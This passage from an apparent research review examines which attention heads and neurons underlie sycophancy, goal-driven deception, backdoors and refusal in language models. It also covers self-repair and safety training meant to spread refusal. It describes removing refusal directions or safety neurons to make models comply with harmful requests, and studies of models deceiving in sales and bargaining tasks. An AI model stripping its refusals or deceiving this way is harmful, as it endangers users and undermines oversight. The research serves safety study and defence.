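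Pandey also turned off all the attention heads, then turned them back on, starting with the highest-ranked shared heads. With two heads running, Gemma-2-2B agreed with 58 percent of wrong claims, compared with 32 percent for the intact model in this test. With one head running, Phi-4 agreed with 41 percent, compared with 1 percent when intact. Pandey concludes that these few heads are sufficient for sycophancy.

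These heads are probably not a path set. With only one or two heads to move information between tokens, the model may be unable to work out what the user has claimed, and a preference for "yes" would look like agreement. Gemma's results also seem to conflict, because removing all 13 shared heads from the intact model increases agreement, but agreement is also high when two of them are the only heads running. Either the effect of these heads depends strongly on the rest of the network, or the score no longer measures sycophancy when so little of the model is running.

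Path patching gives better evidence that the tasks share a mechanism. It changes only what one head passes to another, or to the output, so it measures the effect of each connection. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections on sycophancy had a correlation of 0.993 with their effects on true/false judgement. Pandey found similarly high correlations in Phi-4.

However, the same heads can serve different purposes. When Pandey asked about matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, many of the same heads ranked highly, but they wrote along a direction almost perpendicular to the one for factual errors. Zeroing them changed agreement only slightly, and whether it rose or fell depended on the model. A monitor that measured only how active these heads were could not distinguish a factual error from a difference of opinion.

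In 70-billion-parameter models, replacing the shared heads with their average outputs had no clear effect on agreement, so the results for small models may not apply to large ones.

### Deception that serves a goal

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, studied deception by models that were not told to deceive. They gave four reasoning models tasks in which deception can help them, such as playing a bluffing card game, selling a used car with hidden defects, or negotiating a job offer. The rules of each task determine what counts as deception. For example, a car seller deceives by choosing to conceal a known defect, and a job candidate deceives by inventing a higher offer from another employer.

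The models reason in writing before they act, so Merrill and Srivastava looked for the sentence at which a model commits to deceiving. They kept the reasoning up to sentence $k$, let the model finish it 50 times, and counted how many of the endings were deceptive. The change caused by one sentence is

$$\Delta_k = p(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{sentences } 1 \text{ to } k) - p(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{sentences } 1 \text{ to } k-1).$$

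They call a sentence a deceptive commitment if it raises this probability by more than 30 percentage points. In one example, an investment adviser weighs the client's interests against a commission, and the commitment is the sentence in which the model decides to recommend the product that pays the higher commission.

Their patching experiment pairs a deceptive sentence that the model wrote with an honest continuation from the same point in its reasoning. They run the model on the deceptive sentence, but replace the activations of selected heads with those from the honest continuation, token by token. They then measure how much this lowers the probability of the deceptive sentence, calculated as the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

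They ranked the heads by using gradients to estimate the effect of patching each one. Using only the card game, they tried the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until the probability fell by at least half on a validation set. They then tested the same heads on new card games and on the other tasks. The table gives the percentage fall in probability.

| Model | Heads selected | New card games: selected heads | New card games: random heads | New card games: selected heads, unrelated deceptive activations | Other tasks: selected heads | Other tasks: random heads | Other tasks: selected heads, unrelated deceptive activations |
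|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 32 of 784 | 57.6 | 10.4 | 32.5 | 52.8 | 12.6 | 18.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 64 of 1,920 | 53.2 | 13.6 | 34.3 | 48.2 | 11.4 | 20.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 of 1,024 | 45.5 | 2.5 | 34.2 | 30.7 | 3.1 | 21.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 of 1,536 | 75.4 | 27.9 | 67.1 | 77.3 | 28.8 | 69.1 |

The selected heads had much larger effects than random ones. Random heads from the same layers had about as small an effect as random heads from the whole model, so the selected heads' layers don't explain their larger effect. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, patching the 32 selected heads lowered the probability by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.4 percent for random heads from the whole model and 12.4 percent for random heads from the same layers.

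A more demanding control used the same heads, but took the replacement activations from deceptive sentences in unrelated reasoning. This control produced more than half of the full effect in every model in the card game, whereas it should have had little effect if only honest activations made the deceptive sentence less likely. In GPT-OSS-20B, the fall was 67.1 percent, compared with 75.4 percent for honest activations. Much of the fall therefore comes from disturbing heads necessary for writing that particular sentence, whether or not the replacement is honest.

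The other tasks provide better evidence. On these, honest activations lowered the probability by about half in the two Qwen models, while unrelated deceptive ones lowered it by only about a fifth. For these models, it seems to matter that the replacement activations are honest, and heads chosen on a card game also affect deception in sales and negotiation. The evidence is weaker for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and very weak for GPT-OSS-20B. A fairer control would use a different deceptive sentence from the same point in the reasoning, so that its context matches that of the honest replacement.

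Even in the Qwen models, the outcome measured is the probability of one exact sentence, not deception itself. For a sentence of 20 tokens, halving the average probability per token makes that sentence about a million times less likely, but the model could still deceive just as often in other words. The patching results also don't cover the many deceptive answers that have no clear moment of commitment. Merrill and Srivastava found such a moment in 58 percent of the deceptive reasoning from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and in only 16 percent of that from GPT-OSS-20B.

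They did test behaviour in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by steering it. For each selected head, they computed the average difference between its honest and deceptive activations. They added this difference to the head's output, at double strength, for the first 50 tokens the model wrote after a chosen point. The rate of deception fell in every task, but the average fell only from 63.0 to 51.9 percent. They consider this a lower bound on what steering could achieve, since the model can return to deception once the steering stops. The result does not show that the 32 heads are a cut set, because the steered model still deceived in about half the cases.

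Their other main result is that classifiers that used attention patterns to predict commitment worked better than chance on tasks outside their training data. Given a random commitment and a random other sentence, they ranked the commitment higher between 64 and 73 percent of the time. Classifiers based on the words alone did little better than guessing. The transfer across tasks is evidence that different kinds of deception have something in common inside the model, but it does not show which heads cause them. Even a very accurate detector would not show that. Huan and colleagues cite a linear probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that catches 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses with a 1 percent false alarm rate, but the probe does not change those responses.

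### Misbehaviour from fine-tuning

A developer or an attacker can also train a model to misbehave, and researchers can then compare it with the original. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looks for the heads involved by copying each head's output from a fine-tuned model into the original. It ranks the heads by how far their copied outputs shift the residual stream along a direction associated with the misalignment, then compares the top five heads across several fine-tuned models.

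This design can show whether different kinds of fine-tuning change the same heads, but it can't establish that five heads are enough, because the experimenters fixed the length of the list in advance. They also ranked the heads by an internal signal instead of the model's behaviour, and in Frank's refusal experiments, changes in such a signal poorly predicted which answers would change.

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling a single head in the most important layers reduced the backdoor's success rate by 38.2 to 60.2 percent, depending on the trigger. This suggests that backdoors depend on unusually few heads, but it is hard to be sure because the experimenters used Zhou and colleagues' equal-attention ablation, which had a far larger effect on refusal than shrinking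 heads' outputs did.

One head might matter so much for a backdoor because the model has to detect a few trigger tokens somewhere in the prompt, and a head that attends equally to everything can't pick them out. Deception that arises from a conflict of interest has no such trigger, and the relevant information may be spread across a whole conversation. A small cut set for backdoors is therefore weak evidence that one exists for other kinds of deception.

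Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also mislead experimenters. Suppose a model deceives only when it does not recognise a test. Removing a head that helps it recognise tests would then increase deception, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the head kept the model honest. The experimenter could also overlook a head that the model needs in order to deceive, because removing it would change nothing if the model was not deceiving during the test. To avoid both errors, the experimenter would need to measure, under every mask, whether the model still recognises the test.

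### From prompted lies to unprompted deception

The results on prompted lies seem a poor guide to how many heads unprompted deception depends on. A model told to lie can simply follow the instruction, whereas a model that deceives to reach a goal has to decide to do so based on incentives in the situation. Removing heads that attend to the word "lie" would not affect that decision.

The length of the answer also matters. Campbell and colleagues, who call their setting a toy scenario, measured the choice between two words, and Huan and colleagues found their twelve-head result with one-word answers. The models that Merrill and Srivastava studied wrote dozens of sentences before acting, and each sentence became input for the next. If an intervention prevents one deceptive step in such a long output, the model still has many later chances to take another.

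Some parts of the mechanism probably carry over. A model that deliberately misleads someone has to represent what is true, whether or not the prompt asks for a lie. The overlaps Pandey reports suggest that some of the same heads respond to false claims in both cases. But detecting a falsehood is a separate step from deciding to state one, and that decision could still depend on different heads in each case.

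Researchers could test this with existing models. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama-8B by further training Llama-3.1-8B, so its heads correspond one to one with those that Huan and colleagues studied. A simple first step would be to compare the twelve heads from Huan and colleagues with the eight that Merrill and Srivastava selected. Two random sets of these sizes would share at least one head only about 9 percent of the time.

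A stronger test would be to remove the twelve heads while R1-Distill-Llama-8B plays the car seller, and count how often it still conceals defects. The experiment should also remove random sets of twelve heads for comparison, and check that the model can still list the defects when asked directly. If concealment fell sharply but the model could still list the defects, prompted and unprompted deception would depend on the same few heads in at least one setting. If concealment continued as before, the twelve heads would probably be specific to lying on request.

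## Do other components compensate, and does redundancy grow with model size?

When researchers ablate a component, other components sometimes contribute more, and the behaviour persists. This is called self-repair, and it can make an important component look irrelevant. If self-repair is more common in larger models, experiments on small models will underestimate how many components a behaviour depends on in large ones.

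### Backup heads

The best-documented case of compensation is in GPT-2-small, when the model has to choose between two names. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues found three attention heads, called name movers, that copy the right name to the output. When they ablated these heads, others, now known as backup name movers, took over part of the copying.

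*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured how much eight backup heads compensate when the three name movers are removed. Their direct contribution to the correct name's margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68, so the margin fell only slightly. Holding the eight heads at their original outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57, which confirms that their response caused part of the recovery.

In 2023 McGrath and colleagues reported that whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, also compensate for one another. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrows its heads. The most systematic study, by Rushing and Nanda in 2024, identified two causes. First, the model normalises (rescales) the residual stream before using it, so removing one contribution can increase the effect of the others. Second, a small number of late neurons normally counteract an earlier head's output,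 and do so less when that head is removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that this compensation, known as self-repair, is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

Single ablation cannot distinguish a head that has a backup, or the backup itself, from a head that does nothing, as in the "A or B" rule. Once A is off, removing B ends the behaviour, while removing an irrelevant head still changes nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and single-ablation effects in the intact model. When they do, no score built from those quantities can distinguish them.

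The paper's remedy is to measure each head's effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and to rank heads by how much the effect grows. In GPT-2-small, this ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score that used only the intact model. Removing three other heads instead, matched for depth and for the damage they caused, lowered the figure to about 40 percent, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. The method seems much less reliable elsewhere. Its ranking agreed with independently measured repair in eleven of twelve tests on four groups of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

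Another way to find OR structure is to test both removing and restoring components. If either A or B is enough to produce the behaviour, removing A from an intact run does nothing, but restoring A to a run in which both are off brings the behaviour back. If the behaviour needs both, removing A ends it and restoring A alone does nothing. A search that only removes components will therefore find the inputs to an AND gate and miss the inputs to an OR gate. In 2025, Hang Chen and colleagues combined both interventions to recover AND gates, OR gates and a third type in which contributions add up.

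### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like repair is usually a connection that was already active before the ablation. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. For each model, they kept the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs. They scored each answer by its verdict margin, the average score of words like "true" minus that of words like "false", with the sign set so that a positive margin means a correct answer.

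They first looked for neurons that support the right verdict on both true and false statements. They settled on one neuron in layer 18 of Llama-3-8B and two neurons in each of the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, which they call the core. Replacing the core's activation with its activation on the partner statement lowered the total margin by 52.7 percent in Llama and by 53.9 to 56.6 percent in the other models.

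That is a large effect for one or two neurons out of several hundred thousand, but it overstates what removing them would do, because the swap replaces the signal for "true" with the signal for "false". If the effect is roughly proportional, deleting the signal alone would reduce the margin by about a quarter. Even after the full swap, the average margin favoured the right answer in all four models. The core is therefore not a cut set for correct verdicts, at least at naturally occurring activations.

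To compare interventions of different strengths, Ahmad and colleagues put them all on one scale. Let $m$ be the midpoint between the core's activations on the two partner statements, and let $\Delta$ be its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement in question. At dose $\lambda$, they set the core to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the core unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and $-1$ gives the core its partner's activation. Any replacement value $v$ corresponds to the dose $\lambda(v) = 2(m - v)/\Delta$.

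None of the three standard ablation methods lets the experimenter choose the dose. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Zero ablation on the true statement has a dose of $-2$, which pushes the neuron well past the value that signals "false", a form of spoofing. Mean ablation has a dose close to 0 on average, but the dose can be large for a pair whose two activations are nearly equal, because the formula divides by their difference. With resample ablation, the dose depends on which other prompt the experimenter happens to draw.

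The next step was to measure how later parts of the network respond. Ahmad and colleagues selected neurons and parts of attention heads whose output vectors raise or lower the scores of words about truth and falsity. With the core held at dose $\lambda$, they replaced such a component's activation with the one it would have on the partner statement under the same treatment. The resulting fall in the margin is the component's contribution, $E_r$. Within the natural range, from $-1$ to 1, it is close to a straight line:

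$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the component's contribution when the core carries no signal, fitted separately for true and false statements, and $\gamma_r$ is the slope. A component with a positive slope is a relay, which passes on the core's signal. One with a negative slope is a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the core's signal weakens.

A neuron in the last layer of the Qwen model shows how reduced opposition can look like repair. In the intact model, it contributes about $-2.9$ to the margin, which works against the correct verdict. When the core has its partner's activation, the neuron contributes only $-0.5$, so the margin is 2.4 higher than it would have been had the contribution stayed the same. The neuron still opposes the correct verdict, but less strongly, because its opposition is proportional to the core's signal and that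 signal is now smaller.

Of the 81 components that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. A nonzero slope does not show that a response is linear, so a separate test used lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and $-1$ to predict the contributions at $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The typical error was 9 percent of the component's range. A curve predicted the contributions more accurately, and the response levels off beyond a dose of $-1$, so the linear law is a good approximation only over a limited range.

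Two more results support the view that these connections exist before any ablation. Components that read the residual stream along directions close to the one the core writes along tend to have steeper slopes, and how close the directions are can be calculated from the weights alone. The same response appears in versions of the models without instruction training. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation in the cases checked.

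### What backups and counterweights do to the ablation function

Removing the core can have the same effect whether a backup switches on or a counterweight switches off. In two invented models, the core adds 3 to the margin and a helper adds 1. The first model also has a backup that adds 2 only when the core is off. The second has a counterweight that subtracts 2 only when the core is on, and the rest of its network always adds 2. Both models have a margin of 4 with the core on and 3 with it off.

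| Components removed | Margin in the model with a backup | Margin in the model with a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| The core | 3 | 3 |
| The backup or counterweight | 4 | 6 |
| The core and the backup or counterweight | 1 | 3 |
| The helper | 3 | 3 |
| The helper and the backup or counterweight | 3 | 5 |

In both models the core adds 3 to the margin, yet removing it lowers the margin by only 1. The interaction between the core and the other component is also the same size in both. The models differ in the effect of removing only the other component, which leaves the margin unchanged in the first and raises it in the second.

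If the behaviour needs a margin of at least 2 in the first model, it survives as long as the core or the backup is intact. This is the OR rule again, which is monotone and has a smallest cut set of size two.

Suppose the behaviour needs a margin of at least 4 in the second model. It then survives if the core is intact and either the helper is intact or the counterweight is removed. Removing only the helper ends the behaviour, but removing the counterweight as well restores it. The helper is therefore a cut set by itself but not in combination with the counterweight, so the function is not monotone. An experimenter who removes extra components to make sure the behaviour stops may restore it.

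Counterweights also affect the estimates from random masks. When a coin toss sets each switch in this second example, the core has an influence of $\tfrac34$ and the other two components have $\tfrac14$ each, for a total of 1.25. The slope of the survival curve is only 0.75, because the counterweight's $\tfrac14$ is subtracted. Regression on the same masks would give the counterweight a negative coefficient and a backup a positive one, so random-mask studies should report the sign of each component's effect as well as its size.

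The name-mover circuit in GPT-2-small seems to contain both kinds of component. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose of two name movers and examined the ten known heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope by far, $-0.89$, belonged to a head that earlier researchers had found to suppress whatever word the model is about to predict. That head is a counterweight in the full sense because it works against the answer in the intact model.

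The backup name movers had much shallower slopes, the steepest being $-0.13$, and two of the seven had slopes too small to tell from zero. The word "counterweight" also fits them less well. A negative slope means only that a head's contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, which is true of a head that already helps a little and then helps more. The eight backups do this as a group, since their direct contribution is positive before the name movers are removed. They were also found by ranking heads by growth in their effect, which would have missed them if they were like the counterweight in the table, whose effect disappears with the core. They are probably best described as gradual backups, which are active from the start and have no threshold for switching on.

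The case for a single explanation of self-repair is weaker than the case for the linear law. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task at one token position, plus this circuit. In the four larger models, they considered only components that write words about truth, so they would have missed a dormant backup that writes something else.

Nobody seems to have measured a dose response for refusal, but heads that offset the effects of other heads would explain why intervening on 26 heads in Phi-4-mini ended fewer refusals than intervening on ten. The contributions of the leading heads in Frank's two opposing groups had a correlation of $-0.86$ across prompts, so when one group pushed harder, the other tended to oppose it more strongly. This is consistent with one group offsetting the other, but heads that respond independently to the same words would produce the same correlation.

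### Three studies of model size

Pandey's work on sycophancy offers the most direct evidence that redundancy grows with size. In small models, removing the heads shared by sycophancy and true/false judgement changes how often the model agrees with a mistaken user. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the 57 shared heads with their average outputs raised agreement by 3.5 percentage points, with a margin of error from $-10$ to $+17$. In Llama-3.3-70B, which adds newer training to the same base weights, replacing 51 heads raised it by 3 points.

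Patching the same heads still had an effect. When Pandey copied their activations from prompts where the user was right into prompts where the user was wrong, this closed about 13 percent of the gap between the two kinds of prompt in both 70B models, while patching random heads closed less than 1 percent. In Mistral-7B, where removing the heads also had a clear effect, patching them closed 19 percent of the gap.

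Pandey attributes the difference to redundant pathways in the larger models. An OR rule would produce this pattern, since restoring one of several alternatives has an effect and removing one does not. A linear counterweight would weaken the effects of adding and removing a signal equally, so it would not produce the pattern.

Some results fit redundancy less well. If the shared heads were redundant, removing them should score close to zero on the measure Pandey uses to compare patching with removal. Llama-3.3-70B scored $-20$ percent, against $-3$ percent for random heads, so removal apparently had an effect, but in the opposite direction to the one expected. In a separate comparison, intervening on the shared heads in this model shifted the score for agreement by 4.6, against 0.2 for random heads of the same output strength. The paper describes that intervention as zeroing in one place and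 as patching in another. If it was zeroing, removal does still matter at 70 billion parameters, and the null result is specific to mean ablation, which can differ greatly in strength from zeroing.

Frank compared a smaller and a larger model from the same generation in each of four model families. For the most important head found in each model, the table shows how much reversing the head's signal for sensitive content favours a normal answer, and the head's necessity as a share of the model's reluctance to answer.

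| Models compared | Strongest effect of reversing one head's signal, smaller model | Larger model | Necessity, smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | 1.015 | 0.129 | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| Phi-4, 3.8B and 14B | 1.422 | 0.083 | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 0.906 | 0.016 | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 0.137 | 0.105 | 1.1% | 3.2% |

The first measure falls in every pair, by a factor of 1.3 to 57. Spreading the effect over more heads would not be enough to explain this, because the 9B Gemma model has about three times as many heads as the 2B model but an effect one eighth as large. The second measure falls in three pairs and almost triples in the fourth.

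Size is not the only influence. Among the other models Frank tested, Llama-3.3-70B had an effect of 0.382, ten times that of Llama-3.2-3B, and Mistral-7B had the smallest effect of all, 0.015.

By contrast, Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models localise abilities more strongly. They removed the five most important heads for each of four abilities in six models. The table shows how many percentage points each score fell.

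| Ability | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 22.8 | 40.8 | 40.6 | 31.7 | 60.5 | 23.3 |
| Coding | 6.9 | 10.4 | 11.7 | 49.0 | 34.9 | 36.0 |
| Producing swear words | 73.0 | 36.0 | 80.0 | 21.8 | 61.2 | 32.6 |
| Rhyming | 32.7 | 20.1 | 18.3 | 17.4 | 27.7 | 30.1 |

In these results, the fall in score does not change consistently with model size. It grows steadily with size for coding in Llama and rhyming in Qwen, but shrinks steadily for rhyming in Llama. For mathematics in Qwen, it is largest in the middle-sized model. Many of the differences are within the variation between repeated runs, which for swearing was often 25 points or more. Weaker models also start with lower scores, so a small fall in a 1B model may be a large share of its original score.

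Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They tested the Llama models on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the 1B and 3B models, one or two heads accounted for most of the performance on all three subjects, and removing a single head could reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. In the 8B model, no method they tried found heads whose removal caused a large fall. But the heads in the smaller models also mattered for MMLU, a general test with the same format. They seem to help answer multiple-choice questions about facts, so we can infer little from this result about how hazardous knowledge itself is stored.

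### Can these results be reconciled?

The three studies look at different behaviours and model sizes, and either difference could in principle explain the conflict. An ability such as mathematics might become more concentrated as models grow while a safety behaviour such as refusal becomes more spread out, though the mixed results for mathematics show little growth in concentration. Bair and colleagues stopped at 14 billion parameters, and in Pandey's experiments removal still had a clear effect in Gemma-2-27B, so both sets of results could be right.

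The number of heads removed may matter more. Because Pandey considered only the top $\sqrt N$ heads, the shared set is about 6 percent of the heads in Gemma-2-2B and 1 percent in the 70B models. If the number of relevant heads grows in proportion to the model, the test gets weaker with size. If that number stayed fixed, removing 57 heads from a 70B model should have been more than enough, since 13 were enough in Gemma-2-2B. The null result therefore suggests that the behaviour depends on more heads in the larger models. But in Gemma-2-27B, removing just 1.8 percent of the heads worked.

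Bair and colleagues always removed five heads, which is 1 percent of the heads in their smallest models and 0.3 percent in the largest. If this did equal damage at every size, the behaviour would be concentrated in a smaller share of the heads in larger models, but not in a smaller number. It is unclear whether "localisation" should refer to the number or the share. Someone trying to delete a behaviour would care about the number, while an experimenter using random masks with a fixed ablation rate would care about the share.

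Pandey also suggests that Llama-3.3-70B had little room to change because it agreed with only 3.5 percent of wrong claims to begin with. That seems unconvincing, since the expected change was an increase, and removing a direction from the same model's residual stream raised agreement by 27 points. If the model started far from agreeing, a real shift could still have been too small to change the agreement rate. Measuring log-odds would show whether there was one.

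The way researchers selected heads could also create an apparent trend. Frank's procedure first screens for heads that directly favour refusal words, which can miss a head like the gate in Qwen3-8B. In all four pairs, the head it selected was relatively deeper in the larger model, and the screen may have missed equally important early heads in the larger models. In Llama-3.3-70B, a different screen found a head with higher necessity (2.0 percent rather than 1.3 percent). Bair and colleagues have a similar problem, because it is harder to pick the right five heads from 1,920 than from 512.

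Finally, the strongest head could have a smaller effect in larger models even if redundancy hasn't grown. Its effect would shrink if many heads each contributed a little, with no backups, or if every important head had a substitute. Removing heads in groups would distinguish these cases, because the damage from losing small contributions adds up from the start, while removing a head that has a backup does little damage until the backup is removed too. Frank compared model sizes using only single heads.

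There is reasonable evidence that the most important single head for refusal or political avoidance tends to matter less in larger models. The evidence that redundancy increases is thin, because it rests mainly on mean ablation in two 70B models that share their base weights. Pandey did not run that test on a smaller Llama model, so the effect of size is hard to separate from that of model family. A fairer comparison would take several sizes from one family, remove increasing numbers of the highest-ranked heads until the behaviour stopped, and report the number and share of heads removed. Restoring each head on its own, with the others still ablated, would then show whether the heads were alternatives to one another.

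## Can training spread a safety behaviour over more components?

Training determines which components a model uses to refuse, so further training might change how many it needs. Several research groups have tried to spread refusal over more components by switching some off while training the model to refuse.

### Dropping heads during safety training

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to spread refusal over more attention heads in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on its own responses to 256 harmful instructions. At every step on these examples, they switched off each head with probability one half and doubled the outputs of the rest to keep the total strength about the same. Each head that a model normally uses to refuse was therefore off about half the time, so training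 favoured refusing with other heads too. They also trained on ordinary instructions, with all heads on, to preserve the model's other abilities.

To test the result, the researchers ranked the attention heads for each of 50 harmful requests by how strongly each head writes along the refusal direction, then removed up to 200 of the highest-ranked. Before the extra training, removing a moderate number of heads sharply raised the share of harmful answers, but afterwards the share rose much more gradually. The models also became better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal. Four kinds of jailbreak had drawn harmful answers from the original models 38 to 100 percent of the time. After training, the rate was 4 percent or less in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and attack. The two exceptions, both in Qwen2-7B, were 8 and 21 percent.

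Training had little effect on general ability when all heads were on. Scores on MMLU changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, and refusal of harmless requests that look harmful changed by less than 3 points. But Huang and colleagues didn't measure general ability with heads off, so we don't know how useful the trained models are after losing 50 or 100 heads, when they still refuse. Models that had lost about 200 heads wrote very short or incoherent answers. With that many heads off, the original Qwen-7B began 46 percent of its answers by saying that it wasn't sure what the user meant. A judge that looks only for harmful content counts those answers as safe.

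Switching off each head with probability one half gives the fair-coin masks from the theory of Boolean functions, so this training raises the share of such masks under which the model refuses. If refusal needed twelve particular heads, it would survive only one mask in 4,096, so training would strongly discourage that dependence. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (Lengerich, Xing and Caruana, 2020) shows that an interaction among $k$ variables survives dropout at rate $p$ with probability $(1-p)^k$, so dropout discourages large interactions most. Noise stability similarly discounts sets of $k$ components by $\rho^k$, so we should expect head dropout to make the ablation function more stable.

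Random dropout rewards having backup heads, but it need not make refusal depend on many heads, because a dozen backups are enough. Suppose refusal survives as long as any one of twelve particular heads is intact. If masks remove each head with probability one half, refusal fails under only one in 4,096 of them, which is nearly perfect by the standard of this training. But refusal is still a 12-junta, meaning that it depends on only those twelve heads, and removing all of them ends it.

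### Training without the most important components

A more direct approach is to find the components that refusal depends on most and train the model to refuse without them. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, usually picked the 8,000 neurons that contributed most to refusal and kept them off throughout training. They also dropped a random 15 percent of the other neurons, to keep refusal from depending on a new small set. They then turned all the neurons back on and tested the finished models by removing neurons that support refusal, or by removing a single refusal direction. The table gives the number of harmful answers to 313 harmful requests. The middle row shows an earlier method that trains only the neurons already known to support refusal.

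| Extra training | Qwen2.5-7B, neurons removed | Qwen2.5-7B, direction removed | Llama-3.2-3B, neurons removed | Llama-3.2-3B, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 279 | 299 | 176 | 133 |
| Strengthen the known neurons | 273 | 296 | 166 | 88 |
| Train without the known neurons | 9 | 289 | 7 | 17 |

Strengthening the known neurons hardly helped against neuron removal, as expected, since a stronger neuron still contributes nothing once it is removed. Training the model without those neurons helped a great deal. The Qwen model also kept its other abilities when the neurons were removed. Its mathematics score went from 80.7 to 81.8 percent and it still answered every harmless request, so its refusals were not just the result of a general breakdown.

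But removing one direction still disabled refusal in Qwen almost completely. Training probably caused more neurons to write along that same direction. If so, refusal in Qwen is spread over more neurons but still depends on one direction. In Llama, the same training protected refusal against both disabling neurons and removing the direction.

The masks helped less than they appear to in the table. Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen on refusals without masks, and tried versions of their method with only one of the two kinds of mask. After neuron removal, each of these models gave between 21 and 38 harmful answers, compared with 9 for the full method and 279 for the original model. Plain fine-tuning on refusals therefore accounted for most of the gain. Huang and colleagues compared their trained models with the originals, so some of the improvement they attribute to dropping heads may also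 come from the extra refusal training.

A list of important neurons goes out of date as the model learns, so in *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) made a new list every 200 training steps. They trained the model to refuse while the current top 5 percent of neurons in each layer were switched off. In a Llama model trained this way, removing safety neurons afterwards led to harmful answers 4 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent when they used a fixed list.

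Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, applied the same idea to directions. "Fail-closed" is an engineering term for a system that defaults to denying access when part of it breaks. Their procedure repeats three steps, up to ten times:

1. Find a direction that the current model uses to refuse, with the optimisation method of Wollschläger and colleagues.
2. Remove that direction and all the earlier ones from the residual stream, at every layer and position, whenever the model reads a harmful request.
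3. Fine-tune the model to refuse under those conditions, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

After training, the rate of harmful answers to six kinds of jailbreak averaged 1.6 percent across five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, down from between 11 and 48 percent in the original models. The side effects varied by model. Llama-3-8B answered 92 percent of harmless requests that look harmful, down from 98, while Gemma-2-9B answered 76 percent, down from 100.

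In four of the models, they then removed a newly computed refusal direction. When this direction was computed as a difference of averages, the original models gave harmful answers 60 to 92 percent of the time and the trained models at most 1.5 percent of the time. Removing a direction found by optimisation had equally little effect on three of the trained models, but the trained Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers 17 percent of the time.

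Removing all ten directions found during the training of Llama-3-8B raised harmful answers only from 0 to 1 percent. When Coalson and Hong instead trained the model with only the latest direction removed each time, removing all ten raised the rate to 97 percent. They conclude that the ten directions are redundant. But the last training round removes exactly those ten, so the test closely matches the training conditions. Removing one new direction raised harmful answers more than removing the ten old ones together. The test of the ten shows that they are not a cut set, because something else can maintain refusal without them. It doesn't show that each of the ten could do so alone, and five of them were barely active on harmful requests.

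### What happens when neurons are removed afterwards

Coalson and Hong also removed safety-related neurons from four models, although they had trained the models to withstand only the loss of directions. In three of the original models, they could raise apparent compliance with harmful requests to at least 85 percent while lowering average accuracy on six general tests by less than 8 percent. In the trained models, reaching that level of compliance lowered accuracy by about 19 percent. Llama-3-8B was the most robust model before training, when its compliance reached 88 percent with a 13 percent drop in accuracy. After training, its compliance reached only 78 percent, with a drop in accuracy of nearly 25 percent.

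If these are percentage points, a fall of 19 lowers the average score from about 60 to about 41, and guessing would score 37.5. The model would then have lost nearly all the ability that these tests measure. It may not be complying either, because Coalson and Hong scored this experiment by the opening words of each answer, so nonsense would count as compliance. If so, it is even harder than the figures suggest to make the trained models give useful help with harmful requests.

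The greater damage to the model's other abilities when refusal is removed does not prove that refusal depends on more neurons. Training might have moved refusal onto a few neurons that the model also needs for its other abilities. Removing those neurons would do just as much damage, as when removing one of Bair and colleagues' universal heads harms both mathematics and coding.

### Stronger paths and new paths

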